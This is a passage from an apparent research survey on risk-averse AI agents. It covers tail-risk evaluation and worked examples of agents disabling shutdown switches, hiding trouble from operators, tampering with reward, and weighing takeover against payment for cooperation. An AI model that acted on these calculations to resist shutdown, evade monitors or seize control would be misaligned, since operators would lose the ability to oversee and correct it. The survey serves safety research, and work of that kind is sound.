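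Some detectors generalize to new kinds of harm. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removes whole topics from a classifier's training data and tests the classifier on them. The only notable drop was for copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. But recognizing a harmful request on a new topic is probably easier than recognizing that a routine command will delete files another program needs.

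Reward models have similar problems. *Reward Auditor* (2025) makes small changes to their inputs and finds widespread weaknesses on safety questions. Some models show several times as much risk on one benchmark as on another. Gui and colleagues found that failures among the highest-scoring programs depended on which language model wrote the programs. A reward model that passes a test on one language model's answers may therefore fail on another's, including the answers of the agent it is later used to train.

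### Testing where the worst outcomes begin

Complete runs are an inefficient way to study rare failures because most never reach the states where failures start. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) consider an evaluator who can start a simulator or language-model workflow from any state. They ask how to divide a fixed number of tests among states to estimate a policy's CVaR.

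For each state and action g, they calculate σ(g), which measures how much the estimated CVaR varies with what happens next. With n(g) tests of each, the expected squared error of the estimate is roughly

error = Σ σ(g)² / n(g)

The error is smallest when the number of tests is proportional to σ(g). Suppose σ(g) is 3 in one state and 1 in another, and the evaluator can run 400 tests. An even split gives an error of 9/200 + 1/200 = 0.05, while a split of 300 and 100 gives 0.04. If only one state in ten affects the tail, testing that state alone reduces the error to a tenth.

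The method estimates σ(g), which is unknown in advance, from a small pilot sample. On CliffWalking, a grid where the walker can slip over a cliff, its squared error was 41% lower than when testing states in proportion to how often the policy visits them, and 76% lower than when using complete runs with the same resources.

If the pilot misses a rare bad outcome, the method gives the most dangerous state too few tests. In an experiment where language models repeatedly reviewed their own answers, the method's error was higher than that of an even split of tests for two of six models, by 38% and 77%. Bourigault and colleagues therefore average the method's allocation with one based on how often the policy visits each state. With this change, the error was 6% to 9% of the error from an even split.

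When failures are rare enough, evaluators don't need a special method for the tail. If a policy returns x* except in a fraction of runs smaller than α, every failure falls within the tail, and

CVaR(α) = (mean − (1 − α) · x*) / α

For policy P, with its false alarms, calculating the proxy CVaR at α = 0.05 from the proxy mean of 7.8 gives −34, the same as averaging the tail. In this case, the tests that best estimate the mean also best estimate CVaR.

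In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweight the answers by how likely the original model was to give them. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

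Such rare answers are easy to overlook. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When each model gave its single default answer, 0.3% to 16.6% of requests produced a harmful one, depending on the model. After 10,000 samples per request, 17.9% to 99.5% had produced at least one. A separate model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes add up over that many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request with no harmful answers would have a 63% chance of at least one flag.

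### Forecasting failures nobody has observed

Some failures are too rare to find with a test of any practical size. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in deployment would trigger it about a hundred times.

Extreme-value methods try to forecast such failures from near misses. Each test input gets a risk score s that measures how close the system came to failing. The method Schwarzer and Niekum study then fits a straight line to the highest scores:

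log(share of inputs scoring above s) ≈ a · s + b

If one input in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 scores above 3, a straight-line extrapolation of score against log frequency predicts that one in a million will score above 6. But if one input in 100,000 is of a different kind that always scores 20, a test with 1,000 inputs will almost certainly include none of that kind, and the forecast will be far too low.

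On real user prompts that carried a toxicity label, the method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested. The risk was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the system to make its failures easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. However, the training data included the rare kinds of input that the small test sets usually lacked, and the experiments tested only kinds of input used in training. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score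 without becoming safer.

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a standard extreme-value distribution to the largest costs during training, limits a high quantile of that distribution, and gives extreme runs extra weight. This can make better use of a few costly runs, but the distribution describes only the cost that the agent records.

### Repairs that need the hazard to be known

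Targeted sampling and extreme-value fits both need someone to define the harm first, through a return, a judge or a risk score. They can therefore find rare cases only of harms that the definition covers.

Writing the cost by hand also requires someone who can describe the hazard. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model turns a description of the hazards into a program that labels situations as safe or unsafe. In one task, the program marks a robot as unsafe within 0.45 metres of a hazard or 0.60 metres of a pillar. This helps when examples of violations are scarce. The language model also adjusted the program until it labelled 10% to 30% of safe samples as unsafe. That margin is reasonable for a warning, but if the program wrongly flagged 10% of an agent's safe runs, those runs could fill the agent's entire tail at α = 0.05.

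Disagreement between models can indicate missing data without anyone having to describe the danger. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five networks to predict an agent's future cost, and each network skips a random fifth of the samples at every update. The method then penalizes the agent for actions on which the predictions differ.

Researchers tested whether disagreement between the networks reveals gaps in the training data. They took 15 trained policies, removed one region of the training data and retrained the networks. As a control, they removed the same amount of data without targeting that region. They then measured the probability that the networks would disagree more about a situation from the missing region than about one from elsewhere. Removing the region raised this probability by 17 percentage points in one comparison and 10 in another.

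Disagreement among the five networks is only a rough warning. Hou and colleagues note that networks can disagree for harmless reasons, or agree because they share a bias, as the members of a reward-model ensemble can. Removing the penalty also had mixed effects on the agents' worst runs. Above all, the five networks predict the same recorded cost, so all five miss any harm that it omits.

New labels are more flexible, because a person who reviews an agent's latest runs can report a harm that nobody thought to list. But hazardous runs can be hard to find. If only 1% of runs are hazardous, a reviewer who picks runs at random must check about 1,000 to find ten examples. If disagreement or a risk score could select a group in which 10% of runs were hazardous, about 100 checks would be enough. A harm that raised neither signal would be no easier to find, so reviewers would still need to check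 some runs at random.

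## Whether risk-averse agents seek control to remove uncertainty

An agent can improve its worst returns by choosing safer actions or by changing its surroundings so that less can go wrong. It might take over decisions from people, build up spare resources, stop its operators from shutting it down, or tamper with the signal that delivers its reward. Each of these can narrow the spread of its proxy return, so a risk-averse agent may value them more than a risk-neutral agent, which maximizes average return.

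Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse earns a reward of 100 in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, its operators shut it down early and it earns 20. It can disable the off switch and earn 100 − c on every run, where c is the reward it loses by doing so.

| Objective | Score with the switch working | Most the agent will pay to disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 96 | 4 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.05 | 73.9 | 26.1 |
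| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 60 | 40 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 20 | 80 |

The operators may have had a good reason to use the switch, such as a person standing in an aisle. If the proxy omits that reason, shutdown is only a loss to the agent, and every risk measure except VaR at α = 0.1 makes it willing to give up more to prevent that loss.

The result changes if the agent's attempt can fail. Suppose disabling the switch does not reduce the agent's reward, but if the agent fails, its operators catch it and it earns 0. The risk-neutral agent tries if the chance of failure is below 4%. This threshold falls to 1.8% with entropic risk at β = −0.05, and to 0.8% with CVaR at α = 0.01. Risk aversion can therefore make an agent more willing to give up a lot of reward for control that is certain, and less willing to attempt control that requires little sacrifice but might fail.

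### Smaller losses and less likely losses

Economists have studied a similar choice. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes spending that makes a loss smaller (self-insurance) from spending that makes it less likely (self-protection). A sprinkler system is mainly self-insurance against fire, and a lock is self-protection against burglary. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1985) shows that a more risk-averse person spends more on self-insurance but doesn't always spend more on self-protection.

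The warehouse agent illustrates both. Suppose it can give up 1.5 in reward to keep a backup copy of its work, which cuts the loss from a shutdown from 80 to 60. The backup saves only 1 on average, so the risk-neutral agent refuses. An agent that uses entropic risk accepts at any β below about −0.006, where lower values mean more caution.

Now suppose the agent can give up 1.5 of its return to hide signs of trouble from its operators, which halves the chance of a shutdown to 2.5%. Fewer shutdowns raise its average return by 2, more than the 1.5 it gives up, so a risk-neutral agent accepts. A moderately risk-averse agent also accepts, but the agent refuses once β falls below about −0.46. Hiding the signs lowers its return in the worst case, where operators shut it down anyway, from 20 to 18.5, and a very cautious agent cares more about its return in that case than about making the case rarer.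 The same reversal occurs under CVaR, where the agent refuses at every α below about 0.025.

A more risk-averse agent values spare resources and backups more, but it may not place more value on an imperfect defence against shutdown. Complete control removes the worst case altogether, so if the agent's utility function is concave, the most it will give up for complete control always rises with its risk aversion.

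### Agents that secure their own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that even risk-neutral agents may seek control. They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 rating how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. It can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

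If the reward follows the camera, the agent gets the most reward by keeping the paper in front of it. The agent therefore has a reason to stop people from taking the paper away, and it can always use more resources to make this a little less likely. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with people for those resources. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent can think of the hypothesis that reward follows the camera, has no strong bias against it and can test it without losing much reward.

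Risk aversion changes how much return the agent will give up for this extra security. Suppose tampering with the signal gives a return of 1,000, but in 1% of runs people restore the original signal and the agent gets nothing. A risk-neutral agent would give up at most 5 to halve the chance of restoration. An agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.01 would give up as much as 500, but at α = 0.005 it would give up nothing, because its worst 0.5% of runs would still return nothing. Tampering is most attractive to a cautious agent if nobody can undo it, because cautious agents favor exploits that work every time.

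### The case that risk aversion deters takeover

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill draw the opposite conclusion in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They consider a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, that could try to take over the world. Because the attempt might fail, a sufficiently risk-averse AI would prefer a modest payment for cooperating, which people could afford.

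Their AI is risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, whereas the warehouse agent is risk-averse about its return on a task. They recommend training AIs to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. Here α measures risk aversion and is not the tail fraction used in CVaR. This is the exponential utility behind entropic risk, and economists call the attitude constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA.

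In the main example, α is 0.01. A takeover attempt has a 50% chance of gaining everything and a 50% chance of leaving the AI with nothing. If the AI cooperates, it expects a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised. Utility can't exceed 1, so the takeover attempt is worth at most 0.5, however large the prize. Cooperation is worth more if the promised payment is about $394 or higher. If the AI discounts future pay by 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day.

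More generally, if p is the probability of payment and s the probability that a takeover succeeds, the payment must exceed

(1/α) · log(p / (p − s))

A risk-neutral AI would instead require a share s/p of everything it could gain. The table gives dollar amounts rounded up.

| Chance of payment | Chance that takeover succeeds | Payment to risk-averse AI | Payment to risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
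| 51% | 50% | $394 | 98% of everything |
| 99% | 50% | $71 | 51% of everything |
| 99% | 90% | $240 | 91% of everything |
| 99% | 98% | $460 | 99% of everything |
| 99% | Over 99% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying the AI far more than the minimum, in case developers misjudge its risk aversion or its trust in the developers. Much weaker risk aversion could also work, though with an α of 0.000001, the first payment in the table rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think a very capable AI's work would easily earn this back.

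Too much risk aversion favours small, reliable misbehaviour, just as it can favour expensive but certain control. For example, an AI might have to choose between stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success and cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. It would cooperate at a risk-aversion coefficient (α) of 0.01 but steal at any α above about 0.07.

They chose CARA partly because its upper limit on utility caps the appeal of takeover. It also makes the AI's choices independent of its existing wealth, so the AI doesn't take more risks as it gets richer. They argue that the AI would have little reason to abandon CARA on reflection, since CARA violates none of the standard axioms of expected utility. An AI with CARA that rejects a gamble once also rejects any number of independent repetitions of it.

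### Why money and task reward can call for different attitudes

Making an AI risk-averse about its own money may not make it risk-averse about its work. Thornley and MacAskill compare such an AI to a hedge fund trader who is cautious with personal savings but whose bonus rewards taking more risk with the fund's money.

One of their proposed training methods makes the distinction exact. Payment-augmented reinforcement learning pays an AI during training according to its reward. If G is the return and k a scaling constant, the payments satisfy

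u(final wealth) = k · G + u(initial wealth)

With α and k both at 0.01 and no initial wealth, a return of 45 earns about $60, a return of 90 earns about $230, and a return of 0 earns nothing. The AI is indifferent between a certain return of 45 and an even chance of 90 or 0, so it is also indifferent between a certain $60 and an even chance of $230 or nothing. It is therefore risk-neutral in return but risk-averse in money. In the warehouse example, such an agent would still give up only 4 units of return to disable the switch.

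Thornley and MacAskill argue that risk aversion over money is unusually easy to reward accurately, because designers can calculate which of two gambles the AI should choose without listing everything that people value. Risk aversion could then serve as a backup if the rest of the reward is wrong.

But the payments in the payment-augmented method depend on the ordinary reward, so errors in the reward also affect the payments. If cheating gets a high reward, the AI earns money by cheating. Thornley and MacAskill accept that developers might mistakenly train an AI to cheat, but reply that an AI that cheats on tasks could, at least in principle, still be cautious about resources. Their proposal is meant to prevent such an AI from rebelling, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to avoid omitted harms that leave its pay unchanged.

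### Takeover to prevent catastrophe

A risk-averse AI cares greatly about very bad outcomes, and a successful takeover might let it prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill test this with an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. It applies the same utility function, with α = 0.01, to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Each dollar can create one blue paperclip or prevent one red one.

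A catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips has a utility of about −485 million, while no number of blue paperclips can bring the utility above 1. Suppose the catastrophe has a 20% chance of occurring unless the AI takes over, and a takeover attempt succeeds half the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 10% if the AI attempts takeover and 20% if it cooperates, which seems to favour takeover.

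However, the AI receives its payment in 51% of the catastrophes that follow cooperation. Spending $394 on making blue paperclips raises the utility of a catastrophe from −485 million to about −9.4 million, removing 98% of the loss. The chance of a catastrophe without the payment is 9.8% if the AI cooperates, slightly less than the 10% if it attempts a takeover, so it cooperates.

The argument holds only if payment would help in catastrophic worlds more often than takeover would prevent the catastrophe. In the example, payment is equally likely whether or not the catastrophe occurs. If a war or economic collapse made payment less likely, say 40% in catastrophic worlds, cooperation would leave a 12% chance of unrelieved catastrophe. The AI would then attempt takeover no matter how much people offered.

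Critics add that some catastrophes may be all-or-nothing. If the AI expects a war whose winner decides how many red paperclips exist, a few hundred dollars may not reduce the loss. Defenders reply that even a fairly small chance of limiting the damage would restore the AI's caution about resources. But under the formula, that caution isn't enough to make the AI cooperate. If takeover has a 50% chance of success, the AI will cooperate only if the payment would limit the damage in more than half of the catastrophic cases.

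The same concern for catastrophe could also make a risk-averse AI disobey instructions. Suppose the AI can spend its payment usefully in a fraction m of catastrophic worlds. It will then follow an instruction that multiplies the risk of catastrophe by up to 1/(1 − m), which is 2 when m is 50% and 10 when m is 90%. An instruction might raise a tiny risk a thousandfold, and the AI would then obey only if m were above 99.9%.

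Thornley and MacAskill warn that a risk-averse AI concerned only with human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. They therefore advise against giving CARA preferences to an AI that pursues welfare without constraints. They prefer AIs that follow instructions within limits. For such an AI, a catastrophe would be a serious failure to follow its instructions or respect its limits.

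### Takeover to make the future more predictable

A risk-averse AI might also want control because people are unpredictable. Even a small purchase changes whom people meet and which children they have, and these changes could greatly affect the number of paperclips in the distant future. An AI that controlled the world would be less exposed to such chance effects.

Thornley and MacAskill model this by adding a random number of paperclips, Y, to every outcome except successful takeover. Let M be the average of exp(−αY), which can grow without limit as Y becomes more variable. Ignoring a term that becomes negligible when M is large, the AI cooperates if

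M · (0.49 + 0.51 · exp(−αx)) < 0.5 · M

where x is the payment. M cancels out, because a failed takeover leaves the AI as exposed to chance as cooperation does. If successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, the required payment without the added uncertainty is enough for 392.95 paperclips. However variable Y is, the payment never has to exceed what would buy 393.18.

This calculation assumes that Y has the same distribution after cooperation as after a failed takeover. Suppose instead that Y is normally distributed with a mean of zero in both cases, and has a standard deviation of 1,000 after a failed takeover. If the standard deviation after cooperation is above about 1,000.2, no payment is enough. With a 99% chance of payment instead of 51%, the limit rises to about 1,038, which is still less than 4% higher than after a failed takeover. The AI could just as easily see more uncertainty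 in a failed takeover, which would favour cooperation. Small differences between the two cases could therefore determine the AI's choice, so the argument doesn't show that payment outweighs long-run uncertainty in general.

### When takeover is nearly certain to succeed

Everything so far depends on takeover being riskier than cooperation. With α at 0.01, a guaranteed payment of $800 has a utility of 0.9997, so an AI would attempt takeover only if its chance of success was above 99.97%. If the AI believes the promise of payment has only a 99% chance of being kept, the threshold falls to just under 99%. Raising a payment this large barely changes the threshold, which depends almost entirely on how much the AI trusts the promise.

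Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be confident enough to rebel. They place their hopes in earlier, weaker AIs, which may suspect that an apparent opportunity to rebel is a test or that people are watching. Developers could pay those AIs to reveal their true goals or to help align later systems. To earn the AIs' trust, developers could pay reliably during training and deployment, state their commitments publicly, and set up a legal trust to honour agreements.

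One objection critics raise to this plan is that an AI may gain control gradually, for example by slowly changing what people value, without ever risking everything. If each step is nearly certain to succeed and doesn't endanger the AI's pay, risk aversion gives it little reason to stop. This resembles the warehouse agent's reliable switch more than an all-or-nothing rebellion. Defenders answer that many small steps give monitors more chances to notice, and that AIs weaker than superintelligence probably couldn't gain control this way.

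A second objection is that cooperation may not be safe either. An AI might expect rival AIs to seize power soon and end its payments. If it thinks this has a 30% chance, it can't be more than 70% confident of being paid, and it will attempt takeover if it puts its own chance of success above 70%. The developers could also stop paying at any time, through error or a change of policy, and this risk accumulates for as long as the AI relies on them, whereas an escape attempt carries its risk only once.

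Defenders reply that a CARA agent with α at 0.01 cares almost entirely about its next $400, so distant dangers hardly affect it. At $10 a day, it earns $400 in 40 days. If the developers have a 0.01% chance each day of stopping the payments for good, the chance that they stop within those 40 days is only 0.4%. An escape attempt with a 5% chance of failure would be much riskier. The reply is weaker at the minimum wage of 10 cents a day. Half of the present value then comes from payments more than seven years away, and the chance that the developers stop paying before then is over 20%. Paying well above the minimum therefore gives the agent less reason to seek control, besides being fairer and leaving a margin of error.

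Some critics would rather catch a risk-neutral AI in a failed rebellion, since that would be more convincing evidence of danger than anything an AI revealed as part of a deal. They worry that a cautious AI would wait until it was strong enough to succeed. Defenders of risk aversion reply that a risk-neutral AI would attempt takeover only if it had a real chance of success, so seeking this evidence risks disaster. They also expect a misaligned AI that cares about small payments to reveal itself in cheap tests, for example by keeping $100 that someone told it to give to charity.

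Payment might also produce poor work, because developers can reward only work they recognize as good. Thornley and MacAskill suggest delaying payment for alignment research until people can judge it. If the AI has a 51% chance of being paid after five years, and good work would remove its 50% chance of a successful takeover, developers would have to offer about $633. An AI that doubts humanity will survive those five years, or will recognize good work, would require more or might refuse any offer.

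### Whether trained risk aversion extends to high stakes

Developers can't give an AI a real chance to take over the world during training, so they have to train it on small gambles, and its caution must then generalize to much larger ones.

Untrained models give only limited grounds for optimism. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between a guaranteed payment and a gamble that was equally likely to pay 0.5 or 1.5 times its average value. The table shows how far below that average the guaranteed payment could fall before the model preferred the gamble. The last row is calculated from the CARA formula.

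| Model | Average value of $10 | Average value of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| CARA with α = 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

All four models became more cautious as the stakes rose, but much less so than a CARA agent, which at $10 million evaluates a gamble only by the worse of its two outcomes. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral throughout.

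Mikaelson and colleagues also found that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral. In a game with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, the closest to neutral the test could measure. Five of nine models were more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own. Claude Opus 5, for example, valued the gamble at 8.0 tokens when playing for a person and 9.1 when playing for itself. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal calls for caution with the AI's own resources, so developers would probably have to train for it. All the gambles had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such choices may not predict how an agent behaves in practice.

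In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether low-stakes training can teach a model this caution. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, with CARA at α = 0.01 as the target. They then gave it hypothetical choices with astronomical prizes, across 98 orders of magnitude. The Cooperate option gave a higher chance of a moderate prize, and the Rebel option gave a lower chance of an enormous one.

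| Method | How it works | Cooperate rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on worked examples of the right choice | About 70% |
| Tie training | Adds examples in which the best options are equally good | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimization | Trains on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adjusts the model's internal activity during use | 39% |

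They found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. A separate reward model, trained to judge reasoning about gambles, scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* adds that training didn't significantly reduce scores on a general knowledge test, and that the learned caution partly extended to GPU time, lives saved and a user's money.

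A rise from 2% to 70% over such a range is large, but a 70% chance of cooperation would be a poor safeguard on its own. A model with that chance of cooperating on each of ten independent occasions would cooperate on all ten less than 3% of the time. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues also conclude that the effect isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model risk-averse by describing the attitude instead of training on gambles. They wrote short constitutions with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its instructions, acted as the teacher. The student model answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, and training brought its answers closer to the teacher's without showing it the format of the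 test.

The researchers tested twelve constitutions on four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. On the standard gambles, the two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The pattern reversed when the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numerical odds with words, embedding the choice in a longer task or having the model act through a software tool. The best students then chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on the two Qwen models, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The 90% and 95% figures are for the best of twelve students, so they may partly reflect luck.

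The training also didn't always produce the right amount of caution. On gambles designed to test this, the larger Gemma student was too cautious every time. That could undermine the proposal, since an overly cautious AI may prefer a theft that is nearly certain to succeed to an honest but less certain payment.

Dhoot and colleagues looked for side effects with questionnaires. All four models became more inclined toward immediate rewards, while their answers about seeking power changed only modestly. The modest change is encouraging, but the questionnaires measured stated preferences and gave the models nothing to control.

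A simulation of the warehouse could test behaviour directly. Researchers could train one agent to maximize its average return, one to maximize the CVaR of its return, and one to be risk-averse only about money. Each could then buy a backup, make a cheap but risky attempt to disable the shutdown switch, or pay more to disable it for certain. If the theory is right, the CVaR agent will pay the most for guaranteed control, while the agent that is risk-averse only about money will treat the switch much as the average-maximizing agent does. Varying the chance of failure would show how reliable control must be before risk aversion makes an agent more likely, rather than less likely, to seek it.

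## What happens when a risk measure becomes the target: bank value-at-risk limits

Experiments with risk-averse agents are recent and mostly small. The longest practical record of how optimizers respond to a limit on tail risk comes from banks, which have maximized profit under such limits since the 1990s.

Basak and Shapiro (2001) recount in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* that from 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required banks and other large companies to report their market risk, and accepted VaR as one way to do so. From January 1998, the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, and the US Federal Reserve let large banks use VaR to set their capital, the funds that absorb trading losses. The rules used a 99% VaR over ten days and, as Danielsson (2001) notes in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, multiplied it by three, so a VaR of $10 million meant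 about $30 million of capital. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains by lowering the VaR it reports.

A trade that earns 1 with probability 99.1% and loses 200 with probability 0.9% has an expected value of about −0.8, so a bank that repeats it for long enough will lose money. But the loss occurs less than 1% of the time, so the 99% VaR shows no loss, even though the average of the worst 1% of outcomes is about −180. A trader who makes the trade once a month has about a 90% chance of ending the year with twelve small gains, and may receive a bonus for them.

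VaR can also favour putting everything into one such bet. Danielsson gives an example, due to Marco Avellaneda, with 100 bonds that each earn $2 with probability 99% and lose $100 with probability 1%. An investor can hold one of each bond or 100 units of the same bond, and earns $98 on average either way. The 95% VaR of the mixed portfolio is a loss of $106, from three defaults. The 95% VaR of the single-bond portfolio is a gain of $200, although it loses $10,000 in 1% of cases. Averaging over the worst 5% of outcomes correctly ranks the single-bond portfolio as riskier, with a loss of about $1,840 compared with about $150 for the mixed portfolio.

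### Why an investor leaves the worst states uninsured

These examples show what VaR permits, but not what a sensible investor would choose under it. Basak and Shapiro worked this out for an investor who is risk-averse and has only their own money at stake. The investor solves

maximize E[u(W)], subject to E[ξ · W] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α

W₀ is the investor's initial wealth, W is final wealth and u is a concave utility function. The second constraint, the VaR limit, requires W to be above a floor F with probability at least 1 − α. ξ is the price today of a dollar delivered in a given state of the world, divided by the probability of that state. It is highest in the worst states, when most investors are short of money and an extra dollar is most valuable.

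A simplified version with three states shows how the solution works. The investor starts with 100, has logarithmic utility and must end with at least 90 in 99% of cases. The interest rate is zero.

| | Good state (90%) | Bad state (9%) | Worst state (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $1 in that state | $0.78 | $0.18 | $0.04 |
| Price divided by probability (ξ) | 0.87 | 2 | 4 |
| Final wealth, no limit | 115.4 | 50 | 25 |
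| Final wealth, VaR limit | 106.3 | 90 | 23.0 |
| Final wealth, expected-loss limit | 104.1 | 90 | 65 |

The VaR limit lets the investor fall below the floor with a probability of 1%. They save the most by using that allowance in the worst state, where protection is most expensive. Basak and Shapiro prove more generally that when the limit binds, the investor leaves exactly the worst states uninsured, up to a total probability of α. These states are the same whatever the investor's wealth or risk preferences.

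Raising wealth in the bad state from 50 to 90 costs 7.2, which the investor takes from the other two states. This lowers final wealth in the worst state from 25 to 23, so the investor loses more there than they would have without any limit.

Basak and Shapiro's alternative limits the size of losses as well as their frequency:

E[ξ · max(F − W, 0)] ≤ ε

In the table, ε is 1. Wealth in the worst state rises to 65 because every dollar of shortfall now counts against the limit. The investor still takes whatever loss the limit allows in the worst state, but now partly insures that state.

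In their own calculations, which use a continuous range of states, losses in the worst states under a VaR limit were often two to ten times those under an expected-loss limit. Losses under the VaR limit were only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. By this estimate, the VaR limit did little direct damage, and its main failing was giving no protection in the states where losses were largest.

When markets have fallen and it is still uncertain whether wealth will end above the floor, the VaR limit also leads the investor to buy more stocks than they would without a limit, in the hope of getting back above the floor. By contrast, an investor with an expected-loss limit never holds a larger share of stocks than one with no limit.

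The expected-loss limit here weights losses by ξ and measures them from a fixed floor, unlike the expected shortfall that regulators later adopted. Basak and Shapiro report that dropping the weights changes their figures only slightly.

### Danielsson's corollary

Danielsson draws a broader conclusion and presents it as a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." An earlier version of the paper, Danielsson (2000), had "for its intended purpose" in place of "for regulatory purposes." Danielsson argues that a risk forecast, unlike a weather forecast, affects what it predicts, because it changes what banks buy and sell, and their trades change the risk.

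A single bank can use options to lower its reported VaR without lowering its risk. In Danielsson's example, a bank finds its VaR too high and buys protection against losses around the 1% point, which it finances by accepting larger losses further out. For instance, a bank might lose 10 in 0.6% of cases and 30 in another 0.9%, so that its 99% VaR is 10. It then adds a position that pays 6 in the first group of cases and loses 15 in the second. Its VaR falls to 4, while its largest loss rises from 30 to 45 and its average profit falls by about 0.1. Its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, rises from 28 to 41, so reporting that measure would have revealed the manoeuvre.

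In the 2000 version, Danielsson concedes that the example assumes the bank knows the shape of its own tail, which it probably doesn't. He thinks a bank could easily design a similar trade without that knowledge. The trade with the loss of 200 supports this, since the bank needs only a rough idea that the loss is rarer than one in a hundred.

Banks can also collectively make value-at-risk an unreliable measure of risk. Before the Russian crisis of 1998, markets had been calm for about five years, and most financial institutions used similar models fitted to that period. The volatility of some assets then jumped from 16 to 40, and many institutions breached their limits at once and sold the same assets.

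Danielsson tested how well standard models had forecast risk during the 1990s, using 72 combinations of six assets, four forecasting methods and three lengths of price history. If a 99% VaR is accurate, losses exceed it on 1% of days. Danielsson accepted anything from 0.8 to 1.2 times that rate, and only 18 combinations fell within that range. For Microsoft shares, losses exceeded the VaR at least 1.58 times as often as they should have in every combination.

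Both models that Danielsson examined did badly in a crisis. Hong Kong's Hang Seng index fell more than 15% in one day in late 1997, and losses exceeded both models' forecasts too often that quarter. The more responsive model's VaR forecast rose as high as 19%, but mainly because the index rebounded 18% after the crash, and the forecast took more than a month to settle.

Data from calm periods also give a misleading picture of how assets move together. Danielsson cites monthly data in which the correlation between American and German shares was 9% when both markets were rising and 52% when both were falling. A model fitted mostly to rising markets would therefore underestimate how much a bank holding both could lose.

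This is good evidence that forecasts from calm periods fail when banks need them, but weaker evidence for the corollary. The tests used market prices, not the portfolios of regulated banks, so they can't show that regulation made the models worse. Danielsson's other historical case, the stock market crash of 1987, involved investors who all followed the same hedging method. Regulation played no direct role, so the case fits the corollary's 2000 wording better than its 2001 wording.

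### The move to expected shortfall

Regulators came to share part of this criticism after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall. A second consultation paper with the same title (2013) listed among the old rule's faults that it "incentivised banks to take on tail risk". The Committee had written that rule itself, but the paper supports this judgement with argument and does not measure what banks did.

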